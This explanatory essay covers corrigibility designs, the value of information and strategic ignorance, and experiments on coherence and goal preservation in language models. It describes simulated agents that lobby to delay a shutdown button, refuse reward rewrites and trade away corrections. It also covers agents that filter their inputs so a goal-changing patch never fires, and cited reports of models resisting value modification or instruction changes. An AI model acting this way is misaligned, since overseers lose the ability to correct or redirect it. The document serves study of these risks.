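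Holtman tests the design in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. A petrol car earns the agent 2 points before people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to hasten or delay the button press. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to, and with enough power it delayed the press for the whole run. Changing the rewards by hand removed the lobbying only when an electric car was worth exactly 2 points after the press. At lower values the agent lobbied for delay, and at higher values it lobbied for an earlier press. With $f_c$, it didn't lobby at any level of power that Holtman tried.

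He then let the agent rewrite its own reward function without giving up any car production. The agent was indifferent to rewrites that would not change its behaviour, such as raising the pre-button reward for an electric car from 1 to 1.5, which is still less than the reward for a petrol car. It refused rewrites that could change its behaviour, including those that would affect only what it did after the button press.

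But $f_c$ alone doesn't solve the heavy machinery problem. The agent calculates both terms from the state of the world, which includes any machinery that ignores the button. $V_S$ then falls along with what the agent can achieve, and $f_c$ makes up for the loss as before. Holtman adds further corrections for worlds richer than the first factory. He claims that the full design satisfies all five conditions, and proves that it is corrigible in a large set of worlds that aren't hostile to it.

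In hostile worlds, the agent can still trade away its correction. In one simulation, a visitor offered it extra petrol cars to remove the correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six, then went back to lobbying. The tea-lover made the same calculation when it accepted a coin-toss patch in return for supplies. Holtman also tried a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, which raised the number of cars the agent required to 5,006. But a large penalty makes the agent easier to extort, since someone can threaten to alter its function unless it hands over two cars. The agent may also devote a lot of resources to protecting the function from very unlikely accidents, such as a meteorite strike.

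The correction also doesn't remove any separate reason the agent has to touch the button. When pressing or disabling the button raised car production for that step by 1%, the agent did so. Holtman proposes that designers make the button physically hard for the agent to reach. In later work he described an agent that satisfies all five conditions and is still less corrigible than people would want, so the conditions are incomplete.

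Holtman suggests adding his corrections as an emergency stop to agents that learn their goals. Such an agent can accept amendments from people without these corrections, but it has an incentive to persuade people to choose amendments that make its goal easier to satisfy. An amendment might also make the agent less willing to accept the next one. The stop would let people halt the agent if its values began to drift, even if it had nothing left to learn from them.

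## How ignoring information can serve an agent's goals

An agent that can't delete its replacement patch may still be able to choose what it reads. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ordinary maximiser of expected utility never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before it decides. His proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has the same goal after reading as before. When any of these assumptions fails, the agent may do better by ignoring the information.

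### Good's theorem

Suppose a tea-lover with no patch has two kettles. One makes ten cups of tea and the other is broken, and each is equally likely to work. The agent has time to try only one. It expects five cups if it picks now, but gets ten if it first reads a report that identifies the working kettle.

The general proof compares the same two options. Let $a$ be an act, and let $e_k$ be one of the pieces of evidence the agent might receive. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every case, so its expected utility is

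$$\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a \mid e_k)$$

An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each piece of evidence:

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e_k)$$

After learning $e_k$, the agent picks an act that is at least as good, given $e_k$, as the act it would have picked before learning it. This is true for every $e_k$, so it is also true on average. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes this as comparing the maximum of an average with the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare it to a government that wants to maximize total income in the United States. If the government picks the best tax rules for each state separately, the total will be at least as high as under any single set of rules for the whole country.

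Information doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a gambler can bet on a horse and win or lose one dollar. Suppose the horse has an even chance of winning, and a tipster backs it half the time. It wins 70% of the time when he backs it and 30% when he doesn't. A gambler who bets only when he backs the horse makes an average of 20 cents per race, while one who ignores him makes nothing on average. She still loses 30% of the bets she places, but this is consistent with the theorem, which is about what she can expect beforehand.

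Frank Ramsey proved this before Good did, in a note later printed as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain about what it has observed, such as a glimpse of the report in bad light.

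The proof assumes that:

- The information costs no money, time or opportunities.
- Getting it doesn't affect how well any act would turn out.
- The agent has a precise probability for everything relevant, and updates it correctly on exactly what it learns.
- After learning, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
- It still has the utility function it had before.

### Information that costs something

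If the effort of reading the report is as bad for the agent as losing three cups of tea, the agent should read it, because reading gains the equivalent of five, but if the effort is as bad as losing six, it should guess. An agent can also read more or less carefully. Economists study this choice as *rational inattention*, the theory that agents cannot process all the information available to them but can choose which information to process. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) modelled the limit as a communication channel of finite capacity between an agent's observations and its actions.

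The theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. The uncertainty of a belief is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

which is 1 bit for two equally likely kettles, about 0.72 bits when the agent is 80% sure of one, and 0 when it is certain. The *mutual information* between two things is the average reduction in entropy about one of them from observing the other. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, charge the agent a fixed price for each unit of mutual information between the world and its signal. They justify this by imagining an agent that pays for each yes-or-no question it asks, since mutual information is proportional to the expected number of questions. (A fraction of a question makes sense as an average over many choices.)

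They prove that an agent with this cost should choose option $i$ with probability

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here $v_i$ is how much option $i$ is really worth, $\lambda$ is the price of information, and $P_i^0$ is how often the agent chooses option $i$ overall, averaged over everything that might be true. If the options look alike beforehand, these weights are equal and cancel. For the two kettles, with a price of $c$ cups per bit, the agent picks the working kettle with probability $2^{10/c}/(2^{10/c}+1)$:

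| Price per bit | Chance of picking the working kettle | Bits used | Cups left after paying | Cups left after a full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cups | 94% | 0.68 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 cups | 80% | 0.28 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 10 cups | 67% | 0.08 | 5.8 | 0 |

If each bit of information uses up five cups, a full reading is worth no more to the agent than a guess, but a glance that makes it 80% sure is worth 1.6 cups more than either.

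An agent's prior beliefs affect which mistakes it makes. Suppose an agent like this starts out 70% sure that the left kettle works, and it still gives up five cups per bit of information. Its best glance still leaves it 80% sure of one kettle or the other, but it chooses the left one 83% of the time. When only the right kettle works, it still picks the left one 56% of the time. If it starts out at least 80% sure of either kettle, it doesn't look at all.

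What the agent attends to also depends on what it could do with the information. In Matějka and McKay's example, a traveller knows how long the train takes but not whether the red bus or the blue bus is fast. If the train is at least as good as a fast bus, she has no reason to learn about the buses. If she knows that exactly one bus is fast, and a fast bus beats the train, she only needs to find out which. If she knows that both buses go at the same speed, she can ignore one of them. Matějka and McKay also prove that the agent never spends effort distinguishing between two signals that would lead it to the same action.

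*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that Sims's 2003 model set a hard limit on information instead of deducting from the agent's payoff for each bit. The difference matters when the stakes change. If the working kettle made 20 cups instead of ten, an agent that loses five cups per bit would read more carefully and raise its accuracy from 80% to 94%, while an agent limited to 0.28 bits would stay at 80%. The exact formula for the agent's choices depends on using entropy to calculate the deduction. With another measure, the agent would still respond less to the facts than a fully informed agent, but in a different way.

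Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, apply similar mathematics to agents that act repeatedly. They say that an agent has *selective attention* if its internal state contains less information about the world than its observations do. Their agents have no memory and react only to the latest observation. The minimum-information principle is to choose, from all the policies that perform well enough, the one with the least mutual information between observations and actions. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the average cost of what happens in the world and $\mathcal{I}$ is the mutual information, this amounts to minimising

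$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{I} + \mathcal{C}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that attention is cheaper. The best policies they look for have the form

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\,\bar{\pi}(a)\,e^{-\beta d(o,a)}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall, $d(o,a)$ is the cost it expects from taking $a$ after observation $o$, including later costs, and $Z(o)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula has the same form as Matějka and McKay's, but it is harder to solve because the agent's actions affect its later observations. Fox and Tishby's algorithm may find a policy that small changes can't improve but larger ones could.

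They test the principle on a simulated robot that carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. One sensor reports its position correctly 88% of the time, and another reports whether it is carrying anything correctly 70% of the time. It can also look at a clock, with the same penalty per bit of information as for the sensors. When the penalty is high, the robot acts fairly randomly and uses its sensors a little. As the penalty falls, it starts to rely on the clock to tell whether it is loaded, because its own behaviour has become regular enough for the clock to be more accurate than the sensor. When the penalty is nearly zero, it unloads on schedule even if both sensors indicate that it is in the wrong place with nothing to unload.

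Whether an agent with a learning patch keeps listening to signals can depend on what it loses by listening. In the drinks example, after one "tea" signal, the agent expects to get nine cups out of ten right. Perfect knowledge would add only one more, so the agent stops listening if each further signal means losing a cup. It gives up the chance to correct its view of the goal, even though it isn't trying to protect that view.

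### When looking changes more than beliefs

Some information is free but affects the results of the agent's choice. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but not if she already knows who the villain is. She rationally refuses to read a plot summary before she chooses. Her goal throughout is suspense, which the summary would destroy. A commenter suggests treating the spoiled and unspoiled novels as different acts. The summary would then remove one of her options, so it would not really be free, and the case would not contradict Good's proof.

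In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes someone will take if she has no evidence about which is better, and puts a dollar in that box. If he is right, she gets the dollar. A friend who saw where he put it offers her a note with the colour of the box written on it, and she is 90% confident that the note is correct. If she reads it she will follow it, because she can't tell in advance which box she would otherwise have taken. Her expected winnings then drop to 90 cents. Schwarz traces the failure to a further assumption, that choosing now is worth exactly as much as the best single act. Here each box is worth only 50 cents to her beforehand, since either could hold the dollar, but choosing without the note is worth a full dollar.

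In Ahmed and Salow's counterexample, the agent can't fully identify her evidence. A clock has one hand, which points to one of 60 unmarked positions, and an observer can tell where it points only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, which is wrong. If the hand is at an even position, she becomes equally confident that it is odd. Suppose she can bet on odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, she thinks each has a 50% chance and buys neither. If she looks, she buys the losing bet and is 60 cents worse off.

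She can't correct for this by reasoning that her evidence always points the wrong way. To do that, she would have to know that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54" rather than "51, 52 or 53", and if she knew that, she could work out exactly where the hand was. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether people can have evidence without knowing what it is. They argue that if Good's theorem depends on the answer, it is not as obviously true as it seems.

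Their advice is instead to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Looking is usually one way to do this, but there are others. The tea-lover could run a wire to its kettles' switches from the office that writes the report, so that the working kettle turns on by itself. The tea-lover would then get ten cups without reading anything.

### Information that changes the goal

Suppose the tea-lover has a replacement patch that it can't remove. Besides the line about the kettles, the report contains a page about coffee that triggers the patch, and reading this page turns the agent into a coffee-lover with probability $q$. If this happens, the agent will use the working kettle to make ten cups of coffee, which are worth 0 by its present goal.

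If the agent doesn't read the report, it picks a kettle at random and expects five cups of tea. If it reads the report, it expects $10(1-q)$ cups. If it can install a filter that lets through only the line about the kettles, it gets ten cups.

| | $q$ = 0.2 | $q$ = 0.5 | $q$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't read | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Read everything | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Read through the filter | 10 | 10 | 10 |

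Without a filter, the agent should leave the report unread if $q$ is above one half, even though the report is free and accurate. Good's proof fails here because it assumes that the agent will still choose the best act by its current utility function after reading, but the coffee-lover chooses by a different one.

The filter is as good for the tea-lover as deleting the patch, since both lead to ten cups of tea. The agent would give up two cups for the filter if $q$ is 0.2, and five if $q$ is one half or more. An imperfect filter would still be useful. If it let the page about coffee through one time in ten, and the page always changed the agent's goal, reading through the filter would be worth nine cups. But no filter helps if the line about the kettles itself triggers the patch. The agent would then need something like the wire, or another agent to read the report and switch on the right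 kettle.

As with deleting the patch, the agent's choice depends on how it scores the future. The table gives a realistic agent's scores. A hedonistic agent scores reading at 10 whatever $q$ is, because it will be just as satisfied with ten cups of coffee if its goal changes. An ignorant agent also scores it at 10, because it expects to keep making tea. Neither would give up any tea for a filter if it could read the report without losing any.

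Designers who rely on a revision patch therefore need to protect the agent's inputs as well as the patch's code. If the code can't be edited but the agent chooses its own inputs, a realistic agent can leave the patch in place and make sure that nothing ever triggers it. This motive may be hard to detect, because an agent for which attention uses resources would skip the page about coffee anyway, since nothing on it helps to make tea. Armstrong's indifference correction would remove the motive to avoid the trigger by giving the converted agent the same score as one that kept its goal, so that reading was worth 10.

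An agent with a learning patch has no such reason to avoid the page. If it treats what it reads as evidence about which drink is right, it maximises one fixed function throughout, and Good's theorem applies. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a related result for agents that are still working out what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, each sees only a choice between fighting over it and dividing it. When they think harder about how they could divide it, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

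London and Mohseni call this *value refinement*. An agent takes a broadly described option, distinguishes several ways to carry it out, and evaluates each of them. They assume that the agent's present valuation of an option equals the average valuation it expects to have after thinking about it:

$$U_0(A) = E[\,U_1(A)\,]$$

It is also assumed that the agent thinks it might find that the new, narrower options differ in value. Under broad conditions, refining is then worth more on average than acting at once, because the agent can choose the better option.

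The tea-lover's report fails their condition. Ten cups of tea are worth 10 to the agent now, but if $q$ is 0.8, their average value after it reads the report is only 2. However, the condition wouldn't protect a goal from every replacement patch. The patch that picks a drink by tossing a coin for an agent with an even mix of goals also meets the condition, because it keeps the averages equal. London and Mohseni measure the benefit of refinement by the agent's later valuations, which makes sense because they are modelling an agent getting clearer about commitments it already has. An agent that saw the coin toss as an arbitrary change would have no reason to measure the patch's benefit by its later valuations.

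### Ignorance in people

People sometimes avoid information for a similar reason. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti wrote in 2000 about strategic ignorance in people whose preferences are inconsistent over time. For example, suppose someone gives any future benefit or harm half the weight of a present one. Tomorrow she will be able to eat a cake that gives her 4 units of pleasure at once and does some harm later. The harm is equally likely to be 6 or 14 units, averaging 10.

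Tonight, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she discounts them equally and doesn't want to eat the cake, whether the harm is 6 or 14. Tomorrow, the pleasure will be immediate, so she will halve only the harm. If she still doesn't know the size of the harm, she will compare 4 with 5 and leave the cake alone. If she finds out that it is 14, she will compare 4 with 7 and also leave it. But if she finds out that it is only 6, she will compare 4 with 3 and eat the cake, which she values tonight as 2 against 3, a net loss of 1. She can't gain from learning about the harm and might lose, so tonight she would rather not know.

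The information doesn't change her preferences the way the report changes the tea-lover's. Her preferences will change by tomorrow anyway, but her uncertainty stops the change from affecting what she does. The tea-lover could use the same method if it knew that the coin was about to land tails. It might hide information useful only to a coffee-lover, such as where the coffee beans are, and hope that its later version settles for tea.

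Some people avoid situations in which they would want something they don't want now. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, note that cashews are hard to resist in a bowl on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. A diner who eats a steak may wish he had never entered the restaurant. He might stay away even if he knows he would order the salad, because being near a steak he wasn't eating would make him less happy.

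They explain why evolution might produce such people. Evolution can't give an animal an accurate understanding of its environment, so it compensates by making the animal enjoy certain actions, such as eating. How strong this enjoyment should be depends on how far the animal's own judgement can be trusted. An animal can learn from experience whether a particular hunt is dangerous, but it is worse at judging whether it can safely skip a meal, because a famine can follow many years of plenty. It therefore helps if the animal gets moderate pleasure from eating and feels bad about leaving food in front of it. For example, suppose eating a steak has a utility of 2 and seeing one go uneaten has a utility of −3 (both numbers are invented). The animal's incentive to eat a steak it already has is then 5, while its incentive to hunt for one is only 2.

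On this account, someone who keeps cashews out of sight blocks a mechanism that evolved because his beliefs about food are unreliable. He may be right to do so if he lives near a supermarket. The tea-loving agent that filters its report is in a similar position if its designers added the patch because they didn't trust its original goal. The filter serves that goal, but the designers might have wanted the agent to make coffee.

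People have many other reasons not to find something out. Psychologists call choosing not to know "deliberate ignorance", which Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel wrote about in 2016. Some of these reasons don't involve a change of preferences. For example, a reader who avoids spoilers expects to like suspense as much after the novel as before it.

### Agents that want a particular belief

Good's theorem also fails for agents that don't maximise expected utility. The discussion of Armstrong's *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, the post about agents that aim for a middling expected utility, gives a simple example. An agent wants its probability for some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video tape would show whether the claim is true. If its probability is already 0.5, the agent does best not to watch the tape, because watching would move that probability to 0 or 1.

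If the agent starts at 0.3, it can't choose to look only for evidence that will raise its probability to 0.5. The average of its possible later probabilities has to equal its present one, a rule known as *conservation of expected evidence*. For a claim $H$ and possible pieces of evidence $e_k$,

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,P(H \mid e_k) = \sum_k P(H \text{ and } e_k) = P(H)$$

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the $e_k$ will turn out to be true, so the terms cover every way $H$ could be true.

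The rule fixes the average of the probabilities the agent might end up with, but not how widely they vary. If the agent watches the tape, its probability has a 30% chance of rising from 0.3 to 1 and a 70% chance of falling to 0. The discussion suggests that the agent could instead ask someone unreliable to watch the tape and describe it vaguely. If the description has a 20% chance of raising the agent's probability to 0.5, it must lower it to 0.25 on average the rest of the time, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. This gives the agent a 20% chance of getting what it wants, compared with no chance if it watches the tape.

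The agent could do better by choosing the witness carefully. Suppose the witness always answers "maybe" if the claim is true, and if it is false answers "maybe" about 64% of the time and "no" the rest of the time. The agent then has a 75% chance of hearing "maybe", which would raise its probability for the claim to 0.4, just inside the range. If it hears "no", its probability falls to 0. No source of evidence could give it a better chance than 75%, because a higher chance of reaching 0.4 would push its average probability above 0.3.

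An agent can look for evidence in favour of something in the sense that it can look where it is very likely to find weak support, as long as it accepts a small risk of finding strong evidence against it. The discussion's term for this is "playing the variance".

A wider spread of possible beliefs around the same average never lowers an expected utility maximiser's expected utility. If the agent believes with probability $p$ that the left kettle works, its best choice is worth $10\max(p, 1-p)$, which rises from 5 in the middle to 10 at either end. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that in every decision problem, the expected utility of the best choice is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Spreading out the beliefs therefore can't lower it. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*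 (2017) likewise uses the conservation rule to derive that the expected value of information is never negative. The agent that wants a middling belief scores 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 on either side, so its graph has a hump in the middle. A wider spread can raise its expected score if it starts outside that range, but can only lower it or leave it unchanged if it starts inside.

Agents without precise probabilities can also lose from free information. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem doesn't extend to them under the plausible existing decision theories. Suppose a tea-lover has a flask with four cups of tea and knows that each kettle has a 50% chance of working. The tea-lover has also tossed a coin whose bias could be anything, and can read a free note on whether "the left kettle works" and "the coin landed heads" have the same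 truth value.

Before it reads the note, the agent expects five cups from either kettle, which is better than the flask. If the note reports a match, the probability that the left kettle works equals the coin's unknown probability of heads, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The other answer leaves it just as uncertain. If the agent judges each option by the lowest expected value that its beliefs allow, both kettles score 0 after it reads the note, and it takes the flask. It would therefore give up as much as one cup of tea to avoid reading a free and accurate note.

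The agent wouldn't have this problem if it could decide beforehand to use the left kettle whatever the note contained. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that, for agents that judge whole plans by their guaranteed value, information never has negative value when plans that ignore it are available, but can when they aren't. Armstrong similarly argues that information can't harm an agent that can rewrite itself beforehand to ignore it. An agent that can't do this may do better not to learn something, or to forget something it already knows so that its later version will choose at random.

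This also applies to the tea-lover with the report. If it could rewrite itself before reading, it would delete the patch or install a policy of making tea with the working kettle, and reading the report would then be worth 10. It needs to protect itself from information only while it can't edit whatever responds to that information.

### Selective attention and self-deception

An agent can ignore some information without holding any false or unsupported belief. The tea-lover with the filter knows which kettle works and knows that it has skipped a page. Even the agent that won't watch the tape isn't deceiving itself, since 0.5 is the right probability given what it has seen. Selective attention is sound if the agent uses its present goal and beliefs to choose what to ignore, and then believes only what the remaining evidence supports. It becomes self-deception when the agent arranges to believe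 something the evidence doesn't support.

Suppose a tin is equally likely to be full of tea or empty, and an assistant tells the agent only good news. If the assistant reports that the tin is full, the agent's probability that it is full rises from 0.5 to 1. If the assistant says nothing, an agent that remembers the arrangement concludes that the tin is empty, and its probability falls to 0. The average is still 0.5, so hearing only good news doesn't make the agent more optimistic on average. But if the agent forgets the arrangement, silence leaves its probability at 0.5. Its average later probability is then 0.75, although the tin is full no more often than before.

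This extra optimism can leave the agent with less tea. A full tin makes ten cups, but if the agent goes to the shop first, it has time to make only four. The agent that remembers the arrangement goes to the shop whenever the assistant is silent, and averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 cups. The agent that forgets expects five cups from staying at home, so it stays, and averages 5. A realistic tea-lover that could choose whether to forget would therefore choose to remember.

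An agent whose goal is about its own beliefs might choose to forget. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter suggests that such an agent could make itself trust a biased news source, then read it to reach the belief it wants. The reply is that the agent has to decide whether to do this before it is biased, so it can't avoid the conservation of expected evidence. This reply works if the agent wants something to be likely according to its present beliefs, because trusting a bad source then gains it nothing. But if the agent wants a later version of itself to hold a certain number in memory, trusting the source may work very well, because the conservation rule applies only to agents that update correctly.

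The filtered report is harder to classify if the agent isn't sure whether its present goal is right. Suppose the page about coffee has an 80% chance of converting it, and the agent thinks coffee is the right drink with probability $r$ if it is converted. In all other cases, tea is right. If it reads everything, it expects $10(0.2 + 0.8r)$ cups of the right drink. If it uses the filter, it always makes tea and expects $10(1 - 0.8r)$. The two are equal when $r$ is one half, so the agent should use the filter if it thinks the page is more likely to mislead it than to inform it, and read the page if it thinks the opposite. But once it has installed the filter, it won't see any argument on that page that could have changed its estimate of $r$.

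## What has been observed in existing AI systems

Researchers can test two of the theory's predictions on existing software. One is that the preferences of more capable systems come closer to fitting expected-utility theory, because agents whose preferences don't fit it are under pressure to change them. The other is that systems keep their current goals when something could change them. Most of the evidence comes from language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. As far as anyone knows, none of them has an explicit utility function or can freely choose the rule that revises its goals. The experiments can therefore show whether a system behaves as the theory predicts, but not whether it does so for the reasons the theory gives.

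### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders because an undecided model often picks the same letter either way. They then described the utility of each outcome by a normal distribution, and chose the means and variances that best fitted the answers. Let $d$ be the first option's mean minus the second's, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their variances. The model then picks the first option with probability

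$$p = \Phi(d/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If tea has a mean of 1, coffee has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick tea 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices that Mazeika and colleagues had held back from the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also made fewer cyclic choices. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random choices.

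Maximizing expected utility requires more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. The utility of a gamble must also equal the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. With the numbers above, an even chance of tea or coffee should have a utility of 0.5. Gambles provide a separate test because the gap between two fitted utilities is based only on how reliably the language model picks one outcome over the other. Mazeika and colleagues compared each gamble's fitted utility with its expected utility and found that the difference shrank as models became more capable. The same was true for uncertain events, such as elections, where the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For those events, the difference had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

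The fitted utilities predicted answers to open-ended questions less well. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

These results support the claim that capability and coherence rise together, at least among models available by early 2025, but not the theory's explanation for it, because no model in the study had lost anything through incoherence or had a chance to rewrite itself. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and suggest that overlapping training text is the reason. Better learning from similar text could also make answers more consistent without any pressure from money pumps.

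### Changing the question

Every language model has utilities in a trivial sense. When a model has to answer with a single token, meaning a word or part of one, it converts internal scores for the possible answers into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a standard economic model of choice uses the same formula, with the scores as utilities. The formula fits any one question whatever the model answers, just as some utility function fits any policy, so the utilities are informative only if they also apply to other questions. The paper found that models' coherence about economic content differed clearly from their ability to ignore features that should be irrelevant.

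Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on how they presented the questions. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But individual preferences can still reverse even when the correlation over many outcomes is high.

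Reversing the sense of a question can affect a model's answers more than rewording it does. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) estimated how large a gain 16 models required before endorsing an action. It then compared a question about whether acting was wise with three reversed versions, in which "no" favoured acting. Only seven models stayed on the same side of neutral, cautious or bold, in all three. Four others switched sides every time because they mostly answered "no" whichever way the question was put, so the original question alone would have made them look cautious. Five rewordings that kept the sense of the question had little effect, and at least 15 of the 16 models still came out as cautious under each.

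Models can also give incompatible answers when they have to state amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether each of six models gave numerical answers to different kinds of query that could all come from one utility function measured in dollars. All six failed. The discrepancies were often large relative to the price of the item, and some changed which of two offers ranked higher. The test assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same, so an agent that valued each extra dollar less as it got richer could fail even if its preferences had expected-utility form. The study also didn't compare numerical answers with forced choices, so a model could fail this test and still do well on Mazeika and colleagues' questions.

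It is also unclear whether a model's measured utilities affect what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) kept a writing task the same and varied only what would happen if the model succeeded, using consequences the model had ranked high or low. Judges rated the work without knowing which consequence had been offered. The paper reports a gap between the model's utilities and its behaviour. This is weaker evidence against utility maximisation than it may appear, because an agent that loses nothing by trying harder should do its best for any consequence it values at all.

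### Coherence in newer models

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested directly whether coherence rises with capability. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote six variations on each, giving seven versions ranked from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model's preferences form a cycle if, for example, it prefers a good cup of tea to a biscuit, an excellent cup to a good one, and the biscuit to the excellent cup.

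For each ladder and each unrelated statement, Ajayi and colleagues checked whether the model picked the ladder's outcome at least as often at every higher step. These are the percentages of cases that passed, with and without a setting that makes the model reason before it answers:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
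| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini version in both settings, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they correctly picked the higher one as better about 97% of the time.

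However, the percentages alone are a poor measure of coherence. A model that ignored the ladder and always picked the unrelated statement would score 100%, because its rate of choosing the ladder would never fall. This may have raised Claude Opus 4.6's score, since its average rate barely changed from step to step. In contrast, a version of GLM-4.5 without the usual later training scored only 10.1%, although its choices followed the ladders closely overall. Ajayi and colleagues read its probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip could count as a failure.

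The study therefore gives good evidence that capable models still have cyclic preferences, and weaker evidence about the trend. It didn't test gambles, so it neither supports nor contradicts Mazeika and colleagues' finding about expected utility. Ajayi and colleagues also warn that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

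### Whether models keep their goals

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. A model that preferred tea to coffee, for example, would be asked about a future in which it preferred coffee. Larger models had a greater tendency to rank a reversal lower when the preference they would lose was stronger. A realistic agent, which judges the future by its present utility function, would rank the reversals the same way. But the models were only choosing between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say that the results don't indicate active resistance to change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues note in *Technical Report* (2025) that some models, without being instructed to, have also acted to keep their values from being modified.

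Arike and colleagues tested language models for *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions over time. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score is how much the share of the budget invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal falls under this pressure. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in such stocks without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

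When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. The longer it pursued profits, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, including runs with 64 steps of profit-seeking. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

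To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense. The models that had drifted most also tended to do worst in this test, apparently because they copied the pattern of the earlier responses. Replacing the whole profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length usually had much less effect. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. If they are right that copying caused the drift, these agents didn't weigh one goal against another when they drifted, and the argument for goal preservation has little bearing on them because it applies to agents that plan.

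In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. All of these kept to the goal of profit for 30 steps under pressure, while GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, did not. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. How well the newer models followed their instructions therefore depended partly on the earlier agent's record.

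Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched to minimising emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

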